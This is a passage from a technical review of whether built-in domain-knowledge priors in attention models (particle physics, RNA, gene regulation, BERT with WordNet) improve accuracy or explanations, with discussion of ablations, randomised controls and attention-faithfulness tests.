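Random guessing among ten classes would give an accuracy of about 0.1. For top quarks that decay to a lepton, a threshold that accepts 99.5% of the true cases also accepts about one in 16,000 ordinary jets in the intact model and one in 2.7 in the zeroed model. The zeroed model can still partly separate the classes. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random jet of the right class above one of the wrong class, falls only from 0.988 to 0.897.

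A bias thousands of times smaller than the content score can matter so much partly because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The size of the bias should therefore be compared with the gap between the leading content scores, not with the scores themselves. Suppose two particles have content scores of 20,000 and 19,999, which give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a bias of 2 to the second score reverses the weights, even though the content scores are about 10,000 times the bias.

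Legge and colleagues therefore counted how often adding the bias changes which particle has the highest score. It does so in only 3.6% of computations, but 85.4% of particles go through at least one such computation. The second figure is much higher because each particle passes through eight layers of eight heads, or 64 computations. At a rate of 3.6%, the bias changes the top particle in 2.3 of them on average. If the changes were independent, about 90% of particles would have at least one.

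Each change can have a large effect because the weights are nearly binary. A new top particle usually means that the head takes its information from a different particle altogether, and all the later layers build on the result. The bias also does more than break ties. Only 0.88% of all computations end with a highest weight below 0.8, so in at least three quarters of the cases where the bias changes the top particle, the new one gets a weight of at least 0.8. In those cases, the bias must have favoured the new particle over the one it displaced by at least log 4, or about 1.4.

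These counts make it plausible that a few altered choices cause the collapse, but they don't prove it. A direct test would be to restore the bias only in the computations where it changes the top particle and check how much accuracy returns.

The model trained without a bias avoids the collapse because its content scores developed without one and could learn much of the same physics from the input features. The drop from 0.861 to 0.849 estimates what the bias adds when the rest of the network can compensate during training, while the drop to 0.405 shows how closely the trained parts depend on each other. Someone building a new jet classifier could leave out the bias and lose about one percentage point, but could not simply delete it from a model already trained with it.

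In this model, the bias seemed irrelevant judging by its relative size but indispensable when it was removed after training, so neither test is enough to measure what the prior contributed.

### What individual heads do with the physics

Averages over a whole model can hide differences between heads. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) examines each head in a Particle Transformer with four layers of four heads. The model was trained on 200,000 jets from the top-quark dataset in which Legge and colleagues had found that the content scores and the bias were similar in size.

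Each head's importance was measured by how much the model's confidence in true top quarks fell when that head was switched off. With only six of the 16 heads left on, selected this way, the model reaches an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. Since guessing gives 0.5, the six heads keep about 94% of the model's advantage over chance. The selection is good but not unique, because 8 of 200 randomly chosen sets of six did at least as well.

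The most important head is in the first layer and reaches an AUC of 0.868 alone. It gives more weight to pairs that are close together (a correlation of −0.48 with the logarithm of their distance) and have a low combined mass (−0.43). Rai and Ganguly suggest that it summarises the faint radiation around each particle, which gives later heads a background for comparison. Three other heads in the first two layers give more weight to pairs with a high combined mass, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.50. Such pairs are typical of the W boson that a decaying top quark produces.

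The network's internal vectors also reflect two-part structure better than three-part structure. A linear model predicts a standard measure of two-part structure from them with an R² of 0.95, but reaches only 0.80 for the best three-part measure. A top quark in this dataset decays into three quarks, two of which come from the W boson. Rai and Ganguly infer that the model mostly detects the W boson instead of the whole decay, which is an easier problem than the one physicists set.

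Some of the heads' preferences probably come directly from the bias. Rai and Ganguly also correlated attention in the six heads with a quantity that is large for energetic particles far apart. Four heads have positive correlations, from 0.37 to 0.55 in top-quark jets. The other two have slightly negative correlations, −0.09 and −0.10. These are the second heads of the first and second layers, and they share a bias matrix because all layers use the same set. Six heads are too few to rule out coincidence, but the match suggests that the bias still influences attention in this small model.

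Correlations can't show whether a head depends on a feature, so Rai and Ganguly also set each of the four pair features to zero before the bias encoder and ran the model again. The sideways momentum k_T had the largest effect. Setting it to zero changed the average log-odds of a top quark by 4.44 and substantially changed the attention patterns of all the heads they analysed in detail.

The result for the momentum share z is unclear. The log-odds changed by 2.69 in the direction that the paper defines as worse, but the text describes this as a slight improvement. The effect may also be partly a reaction to an impossible input. The features are logarithms, so setting one to zero sets the original quantity to 1, but z can never exceed 0.5, so the encoder receives a value it never saw in training. Retraining the model with one feature removed at a time would avoid this.

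### Base pairing in ERNIE-RNA

ERNIE-RNA, a language model for RNA, carries its prior through the network differently. RNA is a chain built from four bases (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself when bases from different parts of the chain pair up. These pairs make up its secondary structure. ERNIE-RNA learned from 20.4 million sequences by predicting hidden bases.

The model page, Hugging Face's *ERNIE-RNA*, lists the scores in the prior matrix: 3 for G with C, 2 for A with U, and 0.8 for the weaker pairing of G with U. A small network turns each score into 12 numbers, one for each head, and the first layer adds them to its content scores. After that, as Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RNA language model and graph attention network for RNA and small molecule*, describe, each layer takes its bias from the attention map of the layer before. The model page specifies that a layer passes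 on its scores from before the softmax. If C₁ is the content score in the first layer and B the bias from the pairing table, the attention scores are

S₁ = C₁ + B

S₂ = C₂ + S₁ = C₁ + C₂ + B

and so on, up to S₁₂ = C₁ + … + C₁₂ + B in the last layer. The table therefore stays in the sum at full size but competes with more and more learned terms. If the content scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, their sum would have a standard deviation of 3.5 by the twelfth layer, so the same bias would be much easier to overrule there. The design also has a practical cost. Fast programs such as FlashAttention don't expose the scores from before the softmax, so ERNIE-RNA has to use slower, ordinary attention.

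Papazoglou, Chatzigoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models*, found that ERNIE-RNA's attention shows RNA structure no more clearly than that of models without a base-pairing bias, even though ERNIE-RNA has this bias in every layer. For each head, they calculated the share of attention weight that falls on base pairs in the known secondary structure. They also trained a classifier to predict these pairs from the weights in all heads together, using 25,715 RNAs. The table gives the classifier's MCC, a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

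| Model | Pairing bias | Parameters | Weight on true pairs, best head | Classifier's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-RNA | Yes | 86 million | 1.6% | 0.32 |
| RNA-FM | No | 100 million | 59.3% | 0.29 |
| RiNALMo | No | 650 million | 69.5% | 0.35 |

ERNIE-RNA is far behind on the share of weight in its best head. Size can't be the main reason, because RNA-FM is only slightly larger. A likelier reason is that the pairing table records only which bases can pair. In an RNA of 100 bases with equal numbers of each, every G has 25 possible C partners but pairs with at most one. If a head used the table's scores directly and had equal content scores, the true partner would get about 3% of the weight. The average over the molecule would be lower, since some bases have no partner. A head could therefore follow the table closely and still score about as low as ERNIE-RNA did.

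The classifier's results are much closer together. On 33 recently published structures, the classifiers reached an MCC of 0.47 with ERNIE-RNA, 0.41 with RNA-FM and 0.49 with RiNALMo, while programs that specialise in secondary structure reached about 0.7. ERNIE-RNA's attention maps evidently contain about as much information about structure as the others, but no single head displays it. Part of ERNIE-RNA's score is also built in, because its attention contains information about which bases can chemically pair even if training added nothing. Giving the same classifier only the pairing table would show how much of the 0.32 comes from the table alone.

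The percentages for single heads should also be read with some caution. Papazoglou and colleagues list 13 layers of attention maps for ERNIE-RNA, which has only 12, so their data may include something other than ordinary attention weights. When they plotted the best heads of RNA-FM and RiNALMo for one RNA, they could not see the RNA's secondary structure in the plots, despite the high averages.

*Zero-shot benchmarking of RNA language models in structural, functional, and evolutionary learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared 21 RNA models, including ERNIE-RNA, without training a classifier. For each model, the researchers chose the attention head that best matched the structures of 40 RNAs, then tested it on 70 others. ERNIE-RNA was not among the top three. The best model, RNA-MSM, receives an alignment of related sequences as input. The runner-up, AIDO.RNA, has 1.6 billion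 parameters and no built-in structure. MP-RNA, in third place, receives secondary structures predicted by another program. Its attention may therefore partly reproduce that program's output, so a good match with known structures is again weak evidence of what the model learned.

### When the learned part takes over

In these models the prior stays in the formula whether or not it helps. An older image model, *ConViT* (2021), let each head learn to ignore it. The heads started out attending to neighbouring patches of the image, as in convolutional networks, and each had a learned gate that mixed attention weights based on position with weights based on content. During training, many gates shifted towards content, and those heads lost their local pattern. The gate is easier to read than a bias scale λ because it mixes the weights after the softmax, so its value is the share that comes from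 position. It still isn't a complete measure of locality, since the content weights may also favour nearby patches.

Conversely, a bias that the network is free to learn can take over from the content scores. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, added one learned number per token and head to the scores of image models. The number depends on the token that receives attention but is the same for every query. It has the same form as PIBERT's penalty for breaking the flow equations but uses no expert knowledge. The network learns to compute it from the token's own vector, along with everything else it learns.

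In the early layers, the content scores produce most of the visible pattern, in which each patch attends mainly to itself and its neighbours. In the last layers, the bias produces most of it, and nearly all patches attend to the same few tokens. Herr and colleagues found the same concentration in the original model, before they added the bias, so the bias mainly makes an existing pattern explicit. The content scores also still reflect this pattern. In the last layers, a token's bias correlates at about 0.98 with its average content score, compared with about 0.5 in the early layers.

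A bias that dominates the attention patterns may still not be enough for the task, so Herr and colleagues trained new models with no content scores in the last layers. On a set of 100 image classes, accuracy was 80.0% when every layer kept both the content scores and the bias. It was 80.3% when the last four of 12 layers used only the bias, 79.3% when the last six did, and 79.2% when the last eight did. The test set has only about 5,000 images, so differences of this size could be chance. The four-layer result is still good evidence that content scores are unnecessary in those layers, because the network was trained without them and could adapt.

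Another experiment by Herr and colleagues shows how much that chance matters. To save computation, they removed the tokens with the lowest biases from each head's attention, keeping 90% of tokens in the first layer and 10% in the last. The table shows accuracy on the full set of 1,000 image classes.

| Tokens removed in training | Tokens removed at prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80.2% |
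| No | Yes | 76.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 78.6% |
| Yes | No | 77.9% |

Removing the tokens only at prediction time lowered performance by 3.3 percentage points, about twice as much as removing them in training as well. Restoring the tokens to a model trained without them made it slightly worse, even though it had more information. As in the Particle Transformer, a change that the network was not trained with lowers performance in itself, apart from any loss of information.

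A learned bias is not a test of whether a fixed table of expert knowledge would be useful. Training fits the bias to the rest of the network, so its dominance in the last layers is weak evidence of how a fixed table would perform there. But the learned attention pattern, in which nearly all queries attend to the same few tokens, could matter for such tables. A table of bonds or base pairs directs different queries to different keys, so where this pattern holds, the table either has little effect or has to counteract what the network has learned. These experiments used images, so they don't establish whether models of molecules and genes develop the same pattern. If those models do, a relational table would have more to contribute in the early layers than in the late ones.

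## Does accuracy improve, and is the knowledge the cause?

Most designers judge a bias by accuracy, and they usually report a small gain that is largest when training data are scarce. For example, the Particle Transformer reaches an accuracy of 0.861 with its bias and 0.849 when trained without it. A gain like this doesn't show that the physics or biology in the bias caused the improvement, because a bias built from random relations also changes the network and might help just as much.

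### A catalogue of gene regulation

scTransformer, the gene model with a hard mask, is a good example of the usual result because Milia and colleagues tested it at five sizes of training set. The model receives the activity of the genes in one cell nucleus from human brain tissue and predicts which of 17 cell subtypes the nucleus belongs to. The mask comes from CollecTRI, a database of regulators (genes whose products switch other genes on or off) and their targets. A regulator can attend only to itself and its catalogued targets, and every other gene only to itself. The full training set has 417,703 nuclei, and the test set is the same throughout. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

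| Share of training data | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.464 ± 0.059 | 0.486 ± 0.066 |
| 25% | 0.869 ± 0.012 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |
| 50% | 0.897 ± 0.008 | 0.899 ± 0.008 |
| 75% | 0.905 ± 0.009 | 0.903 ± 0.008 |
| 100% | 0.908 ± 0.008 | 0.911 ± 0.013 |

The mask does better at every dataset size except 75%, and its lead is largest with the least data. But the runs vary too much to rule out chance. If the runs are independent, the lead of 0.022 at 1% is only 0.8 times its standard error, and the lead of 0.009 at 25% is 1.5 times. Researchers usually want a ratio of about 2. Even 1% of the data is about 4,200 labelled nuclei, so the data is scarce only in relative terms.

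Both columns cover only the 5,558 genes in the catalogue. An unmasked model that used all the genes reached 0.917 ± 0.012 on the full training data, the highest mean. So someone with plenty of data who cares only about accuracy has no reason to use the mask.

Milia and colleagues did not test a random mask, so even if the gains at 1% and 25% are real, they could come from limiting each regulator to a few genes, whichever genes those are. The mask can also come with a second change, which builds the model's overall description of the cell from regulators alone instead of all the genes. The comparison may include the effect of that change as well.

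The two models differ more clearly in their attention patterns. For each regulator, Milia and colleagues take the attention weights on its n catalogued targets, rescale them to sum to 1 and compute a concentration score:

φ = 1 − H/log n

H is the entropy of the rescaled weights, so φ is 0 if the regulator attends to all its targets equally and 1 if it attends to only one. The regulator's importance score is φ times the total weight on its targets. The mask consistently raised φ, as well as the importance scores of many regulators that fit the cell type.

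The mask raises the importance score automatically. Suppose a regulator has 50 catalogued targets in a cell with 2,000 active genes, and the targets attract as much attention on average as any other gene. They receive 2.5% of the weight without the mask and 98% with it, because the mask lets the regulator attend only to them and itself. For the same φ, the importance score is therefore 39 times higher with the mask.

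φ is more informative, because removing the other genes doesn't change the ratio between the weights of two targets. A higher φ therefore means that the network has learned to distinguish more sharply between the genes it may use. But a mask that allowed 50 random genes could well have the same effect, since the regulator's whole training signal would come from those 50. The score can't show that the catalogue picked the right ones.

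The same doubt applies to the agreement between runs. The top-ranked genes hardly overlapped between unmasked runs, while the masked runs agreed noticeably more. But all ten masked runs share one mask, which steers them towards the same genes whether or not those genes matter biologically. If the ranking covers only regulators, chance also produces more overlap. Two random lists of 100 genes share about two genes on average when drawn from 5,558, but 25 when drawn from, say, 400 regulators. Training ten runs with a single random mask would show how much of the agreement comes from sharing a mask.

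### Word similarity in BERT

Language models showed the same pattern five years earlier, when Xia and colleagues multiplied BERT's first-layer content scores by word similarities from WordNet. They tested the change on four collections of sentence pairs, where the model had to decide whether two sentences mean the same or, in STS-B, rate how similar they are. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

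| Dataset and measure | Training pairs | Plain BERT | BERT with WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, F1 | 4,076 | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| STS-B, correlation | 5,749 | 84.4 ± 0.7 | 85.1 ± 1.2 |
| TwitterURL, F1 | 42,220 | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 76.2 ± 0.7 |
| QQP, accuracy | about 400,000 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 0.4 |

The gain shrinks from 1.3 points on the smallest dataset to nothing on the largest. Xia and colleagues also trained on fractions of each dataset and found the largest gains on small fractions, except on TwitterURL, where the same sentence appears in many pairs, so a tenth of the pairs already contains much of the variety. The researchers recommend adding such knowledge to BERT when only hundreds of training pairs are available. BERT learned less well when they applied the similarities in every layer instead of only the first.

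ESIM, an older network without BERT's pretraining, gained far more from the same table. Its correlation on STS-B rose from 47.2 to 59.3, and its F1 on TwitterURL rose from 59.1 to 65.3. BERT presumably gained less from WordNet because it had already learned most of these word relations from its pretraining text.

Xia and colleagues had another reason to think synonyms in particular were useful. Before changing the attention, they added altered copies of the training sentences to the MRPC training set. Copies with words replaced by synonyms raised BERT's F1 to 88.0, almost as high as the 88.3 from the similarity matrix, while copies with random words inserted or the two halves swapped lowered it. On STS-B, though, the synonym copies did not improve on plain BERT.

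This comes close to testing the knowledge itself, but it tests a different way of supplying that knowledge. The similarity matrix also gives every pair that includes a function word a score of 0, which could help or hurt accuracy regardless of synonyms. Xia and colleagues did not try a matrix with the same zeros but shuffled similarities, which would separate the two effects.

### What else could produce the gain

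A prior can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. A mask leaves fewer pairs of tokens, so the network has fewer accidental correlations to fit. Even a finite bias can act as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. A learned bias scale or encoder also adds trainable parameters. Testing each explanation requires a control that keeps the suspected cause but removes the knowledge.

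| Possible cause of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Fewer pairs to attend to | A random mask that permits the same number of pairs |
| Attention to tokens with many relations | A shuffled matrix in which every token keeps its number of relations |
| Regularisation | A random bias of the same size, and a plain model with well-tuned regularisation |
| More trainable parameters | The same added module with irrelevant knowledge |
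| Information that the plain model never received | A plain model with the same knowledge as input features |

*The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, describes a way to shuffle a graph's relations without changing how many each item has. If gene A regulates gene X and gene B regulates gene Y, one swap changes the graph so that A regulates Y and B regulates X. All four genes have as many relations as before, but both relations are now arbitrary. The method makes ten swaps for every relation in the graph.

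A cruder shuffle, which draws all the partners at random, also removes the hubs, which are items with unusually many relations. In a gene catalogue, the hubs are often the most-studied genes. A bias might help simply by directing attention to these genes, and researchers who compared it with the crude shuffle would then wrongly attribute the gain to the individual relations.

The control for an additive bias should be a randomised matrix rather than a matrix of zeros. Adding the same constant to every attention score doesn't change the softmax, so a matrix of zeros leaves an ordinary Transformer. The network also has to train with the randomised matrix from the start, because swapping the matrix in a finished model would mostly measure how much the trained parts depend on each other.

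### Randomised pathways

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied a randomised control to 15 published networks that use biological pathways. A pathway is a group of genes that work together in a process such as cell division, and public databases list thousands of pathways. Most of the networks use a cancer patient's gene activity to predict something about the patient, such as how long they will survive.

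For each network, Caranzano and colleagues replaced the real pathways with random ones and kept the number of connections in each pathway the same. They trained both versions 20 times on different splits of the data. Where a network's published settings were missing, they tuned it with the real pathways and used the same settings for the randomised version, so any bias from this choice would favour the real pathways.

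None of the 15 networks did significantly better with real pathways than with random ones, and three did significantly worse, though by small margins. With random pathways, PathDNN's R² for drug response rose from 0.801 to 0.806, and DeepKEGG's AUC for cancer recurrence rose from 0.892 to 0.897. MPVNN's concordance index, which measures how well it ranks patients by survival (0.5 is chance), rose from 0.632 to 0.645.

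The MPVNN figure is an average over ten types of cancer, and individual cancers show large differences in both directions. For liver cancer, the index was 0.710 with the real pathway and 0.598 with the random one, while for colorectal cancer it was 0.651 with the real pathway and 0.746 with the random one. So the average doesn't rule out that a pathway is useful for one disease and misleading for another.

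Caranzano and colleagues checked that their result was not due to one set of random pathways that happened to perform well. For five of the faster networks, they generated 30 random sets and trained each one 20 times, with similar results. They also removed the most predictive genes step by step, in case a few strong signals were masking the value of the pathways, and still found no significant difference.

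They conclude that the networks benefit from having few connections rather than from biology. To test this, they trained random versions of the same five networks with 60 to 99% of connections removed. The proportion of connections that the pathways remove was not the best for two of the networks, BINN and DeepKEGG. However, they compared the proportions on the test data, which overstates the performance of the best one. The main result could also mean that pathways and random groups are both no better than a well-regularised ordinary network.

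The random versions also found about as many known disease genes. Of the 100 features that DeepKEGG ranked highest, 21 had a known link to tumours when it used real pathways and 20 when it used random ones. In PINNet, which diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, genes with a known link to the disease had significantly higher importance in both versions. The networks evidently find these genes in the patient data, so a plausible list of genes is no evidence that the pathways contributed anything. The real and random versions still produced considerably different rankings, with a correlation of 0.40 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN.

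The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two versions are equal, since some scores varied between runs by 0.07 or more. However, the crude shuffle kept the size of each pathway but not the number of pathways per gene. It therefore removed the hubs as well as the individual relations, and the networks still did no worse.

Rankings of complete models can mislead readers about whether domain knowledge improves accuracy. *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* places DeepKEGG among its two best methods and partly credits its pathways, on the grounds that they should reduce overfitting. But the benchmark also reports that P-Net does poorly despite its pathways. DeepKEGG differs from its competitors in much more than its use of biology, and its randomised version scores slightly better than the original, which counts against the benchmark's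 explanation.

### How far this carries over to attention biases

Only one of the 15 networks, Pathformer, adds its table to attention scores. Most of the others use pathways to decide which genes connect to which units of the network, or to arrange the data as a graph or an image. These designs are more like a hard mask than a finite bias, which the network can override if the bias is wrong. The result is therefore a strong reason to want a random mask in the scTransformer study, but weaker evidence about additive biases.

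Each token in Pathformer is a pathway, and the model computes attention weights as softmax(A + P), where A holds the content scores and P is a table of interactions between pathways. The model uses a second table, which assigns genes to pathways, to build the tokens. Caranzano and colleagues randomised the gene-to-pathway table alone and then both tables.

| Gene table | Interaction table P | F1 |
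|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.609 ± 0.077 |
| Random | Real | 0.614 ± 0.071 |
| Random | Random | 0.587 ± 0.067 |

Only the drop from 0.614 to 0.587 concerns the attention bias, and it suggests that real knowledge helps. But the drop is only about 1.2 times its standard error, in a dataset of 247 patients. Pathformer also updates P after each of its three blocks, using correlations between the pathway tokens, so the network can move away from a random table. Keeping the table fixed would therefore test the effect of the knowledge more clearly.

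*KnowsTFM* (Koloski, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed matrix of gene relationships to fine-tune small pretrained models for tabular data on 42 gene activity datasets. The matrix links two genes if they interact directly, share a disease or share a pathway in a biomedical knowledge graph. The first adapted layer uses the matrix as a hard mask, and the later ones add it as a bias whose strength each head learns. That strength starts at 0.5, which gives a related gene 1.65 times the attention weight of an unrelated one with the same content score.

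This version predicted better than ordinary fine-tuning on specialised data like these, but only marginally better on general-purpose tables. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no graph, so this comparison can't show whether the gain comes from the biology or from favouring some pairs of genes over others. The design also combines a mask with a finite bias, so the result doesn't show which of them produces the gain.

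In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) added a bias from a graph of concepts to a pretrained language model and tested it on 200 questions that require facts from several documents. The model gave relevant concepts 2.76 times as much attention as irrelevant ones whether the bias was on or off, so the preference came from the pretrained model.

The learned bias was about 10,000 times smaller than the attention scores and changed none of the answers, while a stronger bias disrupted them. Small size alone does not make a bias useless, since the Particle Transformer depends on one that is often just as small relative to its attention scores. Duggal and colleagues also tried a version that takes the question into account, and it gained no more than a version with shuffled links.

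The same study shows how to test whether added capacity explains a gain. A separate module let the language model attend to the concepts as extra tokens, and F1 rose from 0.188 to 0.221. With concepts taken from other questions, F1 was still 0.213. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from training the extra parameters, and at most 0.008 came from having the right concepts. A refined version gained 0.010 from the right concepts, which was borderline statistically significant, but the gain did not recur in a second language model.

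Randomised tests of additive biases are rare, and the two here, of Pathformer and of the concept graph, cover only gene data and question answering. Ying and colleagues compared Graphormer, and Qu and colleagues the Particle Transformer, with versions that had no bias, not with versions that had a shuffled one. The biases in those two models also encode a different kind of knowledge. A bond diagram describes the specific molecule being processed, and a shuffled diagram would describe a different molecule. A gene catalogue is the same for every patient, so the network can learn to compensate for its errors or to ignore it.

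### Where real knowledge beats random

*Tracing Like a Clinician* (Mohapatra and Mohanty, 2026) reports a large advantage for real knowledge. Its convolutional network locates 25 points on skull X-rays that orthodontists use to plan treatment. The knowledge enters as 25 extra image channels, each with a bright spot where one of the points should be. The table shows the mean error on 151 test images for networks trained with different channels.

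| Extra channels during training | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Spots at anatomically correct positions | 1.04 mm |
| Spots at random positions | 1.72 mm |
| Blank | 1.94 mm |
| Spots at the average positions for all patients | 2.57 mm |

A network without extra channels also had an error of 1.94 mm, so added capacity doesn't explain the gain. Random spots helped somewhat, but correct ones helped much more, as one would expect if the knowledge matters.

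This result calls for caution, though, because the correct spots came from points that experts had marked on the training images. The automatic method for deriving them from the X-ray alone missed by more than 500 pixels. So the channels gave the network something close to the answer for each image rather than general anatomy. The average positions are closer to what a textbook could supply, but they did worse than blank channels.

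The result for random spots was also unstable, with errors between 1.30 and 2.24 mm in different experiments. Changing what the channels contained at test time made almost no difference. The trained networks seem to make little use of them, so it is hard to understand how the channels could nearly halve the error.

Mohapatra and Mohanty argue that the correct spots keep the network from relying on patterns specific to one X-ray machine. But networks trained with correct spots, random spots or none had almost the same error on the validation images, about 1.03 mm, and differed only on the test images. Both sets come from the same mix of sources, so reliance on particular machines doesn't explain why only the test images show a difference. Cross-validation over five splits gives a more cautious estimate of the gain, with error falling from 1.50 to 1.27 mm, but it did not include random spots.

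Correct spots did not outperform random ones on other parts of the body. On hand X-rays, the error was 1.32 pixels with no spots, 0.78 with random ones and 0.80 with correct ones. On neck X-rays, correct spots raised the test error from 0.65 to 3.44 pixels, while random ones caused no comparable increase. Mohapatra and Mohanty suggest that spots help when the points are spread over varied structures, as in the skull and hand, and hurt when the points cluster on one structure. Even if they are right, the hand result shows that spots can reduce error without being correct.

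*Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tests a model closer to self-attention. In its graph attention network, items attend to each other only along the links of a biomedical graph, much as they would under a hard mask. The network scored 0.708 with the real graph and 0.537 with shuffled links, which was lower than simple networks without any graph. Replacing the descriptions of the genes, proteins, pathways and diseases with random ones had a similar effect, lowering the score to 0.572.

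The real graph beat both a random graph and no graph, and both results are needed to show that the knowledge helped. But the random links evidently harmed this model, so the 0.17 gap between the real and random graphs overstates the biology's contribution. The margin over the networks without a graph is a better measure. The comparison with the random graph is valid only if the network was trained on the shuffled links.

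### When the inputs already contain the knowledge

*Diffusion-Induced Spatial Attention Overlapping Community Detection* (Koistinen, Hendren and colleagues, 2026) varies the model's inputs other than the prior. The task is to find groups of friends, such as classmates or relatives, in six Facebook networks. The prior is an additive bias, which for persons i and j is λ times the estimated probability that influence starting from i reaches j through a chain of friends. The other inputs are people's profiles (their schools and employers, for example), their lists of friends, or both.

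The table shows how much adding the prior changed agreement with the groups users had defined. Agreement is scored from 0 to 100, and the configuration specifies 50 random starts.

| Network | Profiles only | Friend lists only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 348 | +2.5 | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| 414 | +5.2 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| 686 | +0.1 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 698 | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| 1684 | +0.5 | −4.3 | −2.6 |
| 1912 | +2.7 | +3.5 | +2.9 |
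| Average | +2.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

If the inputs contain only profiles, the prior raises the score in all six networks, with clear gains in networks 348, 414 and 1912. If the inputs also include the friend lists, the prior helps in only one or two networks and lowers the average score. The prior is computed from the friendships, so in those cases it mostly repeats information the model already has.

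However, the experiment doesn't isolate the additive bias, because switching on the prior also changes which pairs of people can attend to each other and which pairs the training objective treats as connected. In five of the six networks, the prior keeps only 15 to 37% of the original friendships. These changes could cause part of the harm in network 1684, where the prior keeps the fewest. Koistinen and colleagues did not test a random prior.

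An ablation in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) also fits this pattern. Its language model answers questions about graphs, such as how many links a graph has, and three additive biases are its only source of information about which points connect. One bias was crucial, and another helped modestly on some tasks. The third uses shortest-path lengths, as Graphormer's does, and removing it changed the results no more than changing the random seed did. The other two probably already contain most of the information that path lengths would add.

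Comparing a model that has a prior with one that never received the information measures how much the information helps, but not how much it helps to put that information into the attention scores. Measuring the second effect requires two models with the same knowledge. Graphormer was tested both ways, and its distance bias did only slightly better than the same bond information supplied as input features.

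## Are the explanations more faithful?

A bias that adds little to accuracy could still be worthwhile if it made the model's explanations more faithful. Before most of these biases existed, researchers were arguing over whether attention weights explain anything, and adding a prior to the attention scores makes the question harder to answer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions and then average the word vectors with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, removing a heavily weighted word should change it more than removing a lightly weighted one, and very different weights should give a different prediction. But the weights tended to correlate only weakly with the effect of removing each word, and for many texts they could find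 very different weights that left the prediction almost the same. For one negative film review, the original and alternative weights both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

A likely reason is that each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. If the vectors of two neighbouring words are similar, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the weighted average. Transformers also mix information between tokens, so after several layers the vector at the oxygen's position in ethanol describes much of the molecule. A large weight on that position therefore doesn't mean that the prediction depends on the oxygen.

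In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed, so no trained network had produced those weights. They also argued that finding a second explanation for a prediction doesn't refute the first. To make the test fairer, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They then imposed each network's attention weights on a simpler network that sees every word without its context. The simpler network performed better with the original weights than with equal weights or the deliberately different ones, so the original weights did contain information about which words matter. On some datasets, however, making all the weights equal in the original network barely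 reduced accuracy, so attention could explain little about its predictions there.

The two sets of results are compatible. Attention weights can contain real information about which words matter even if other weights would produce the same prediction. That may be enough for a rough guide to the relevant words, but it probably isn't enough to explain why a model diagnosed a patient as it did.

Adding a prior weakens the test that favoured attention, which checks whether a model's attention weights help a simpler network. If the weights come from a biased model, they may help because they carry information straight from the experts' table, which the biased model may not use.

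The disagreement is unresolved, but recent work tries to build in or measure faithfulness rather than assume it. In *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) called the debate unsettled and designed an architecture meant to give attention a definite meaning. In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) cite work on both sides and conclude that attention can be informative under certain conditions. They try to create those conditions by training attention on evidence that people have marked.

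### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and records the model's confidence after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds them back in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, confidence falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

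Suppose a model identifies a cell type from four genes, and the log-odds of its prediction are

−2 + 3A + 1.5B + 0.5C + 0D

where each letter is 1 if the gene is present in the input and 0 if it has been removed. With all four genes, the log-odds are 3 and the confidence is 0.95. The table compares a ranking that matches the formula with its reverse.

| Genes removed | Confidence, removing A, B, C, D | Confidence, removing D, C, B, A |
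|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Area under the curve | 0.33 | 0.79 |

In the insertion test, adding genes in the order of the correct ranking raises confidence from 0.12 to 0.73 after the first gene and to 0.92 after the second. The area under the confidence curve is 0.79 for the correct ranking and 0.33 for the reversed ranking.

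Deletion tests can mislead when inputs are redundant. If either of two genes is enough to identify the cell, removing one doesn't change the prediction, even though it depends entirely on the pair. An insertion test would reveal their importance, so it is worth running both kinds of test.

Deletion also creates inputs that the model never saw in training, such as a photograph with a black hole in it. The model's confidence may then fall because of the hole rather than the missing information. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2026) reduces this problem by adding noise to pixels instead of blanking them. The noise strength is adjusted for each model until adding noise to pixels in random order worsens the prediction at a roughly steady rate.

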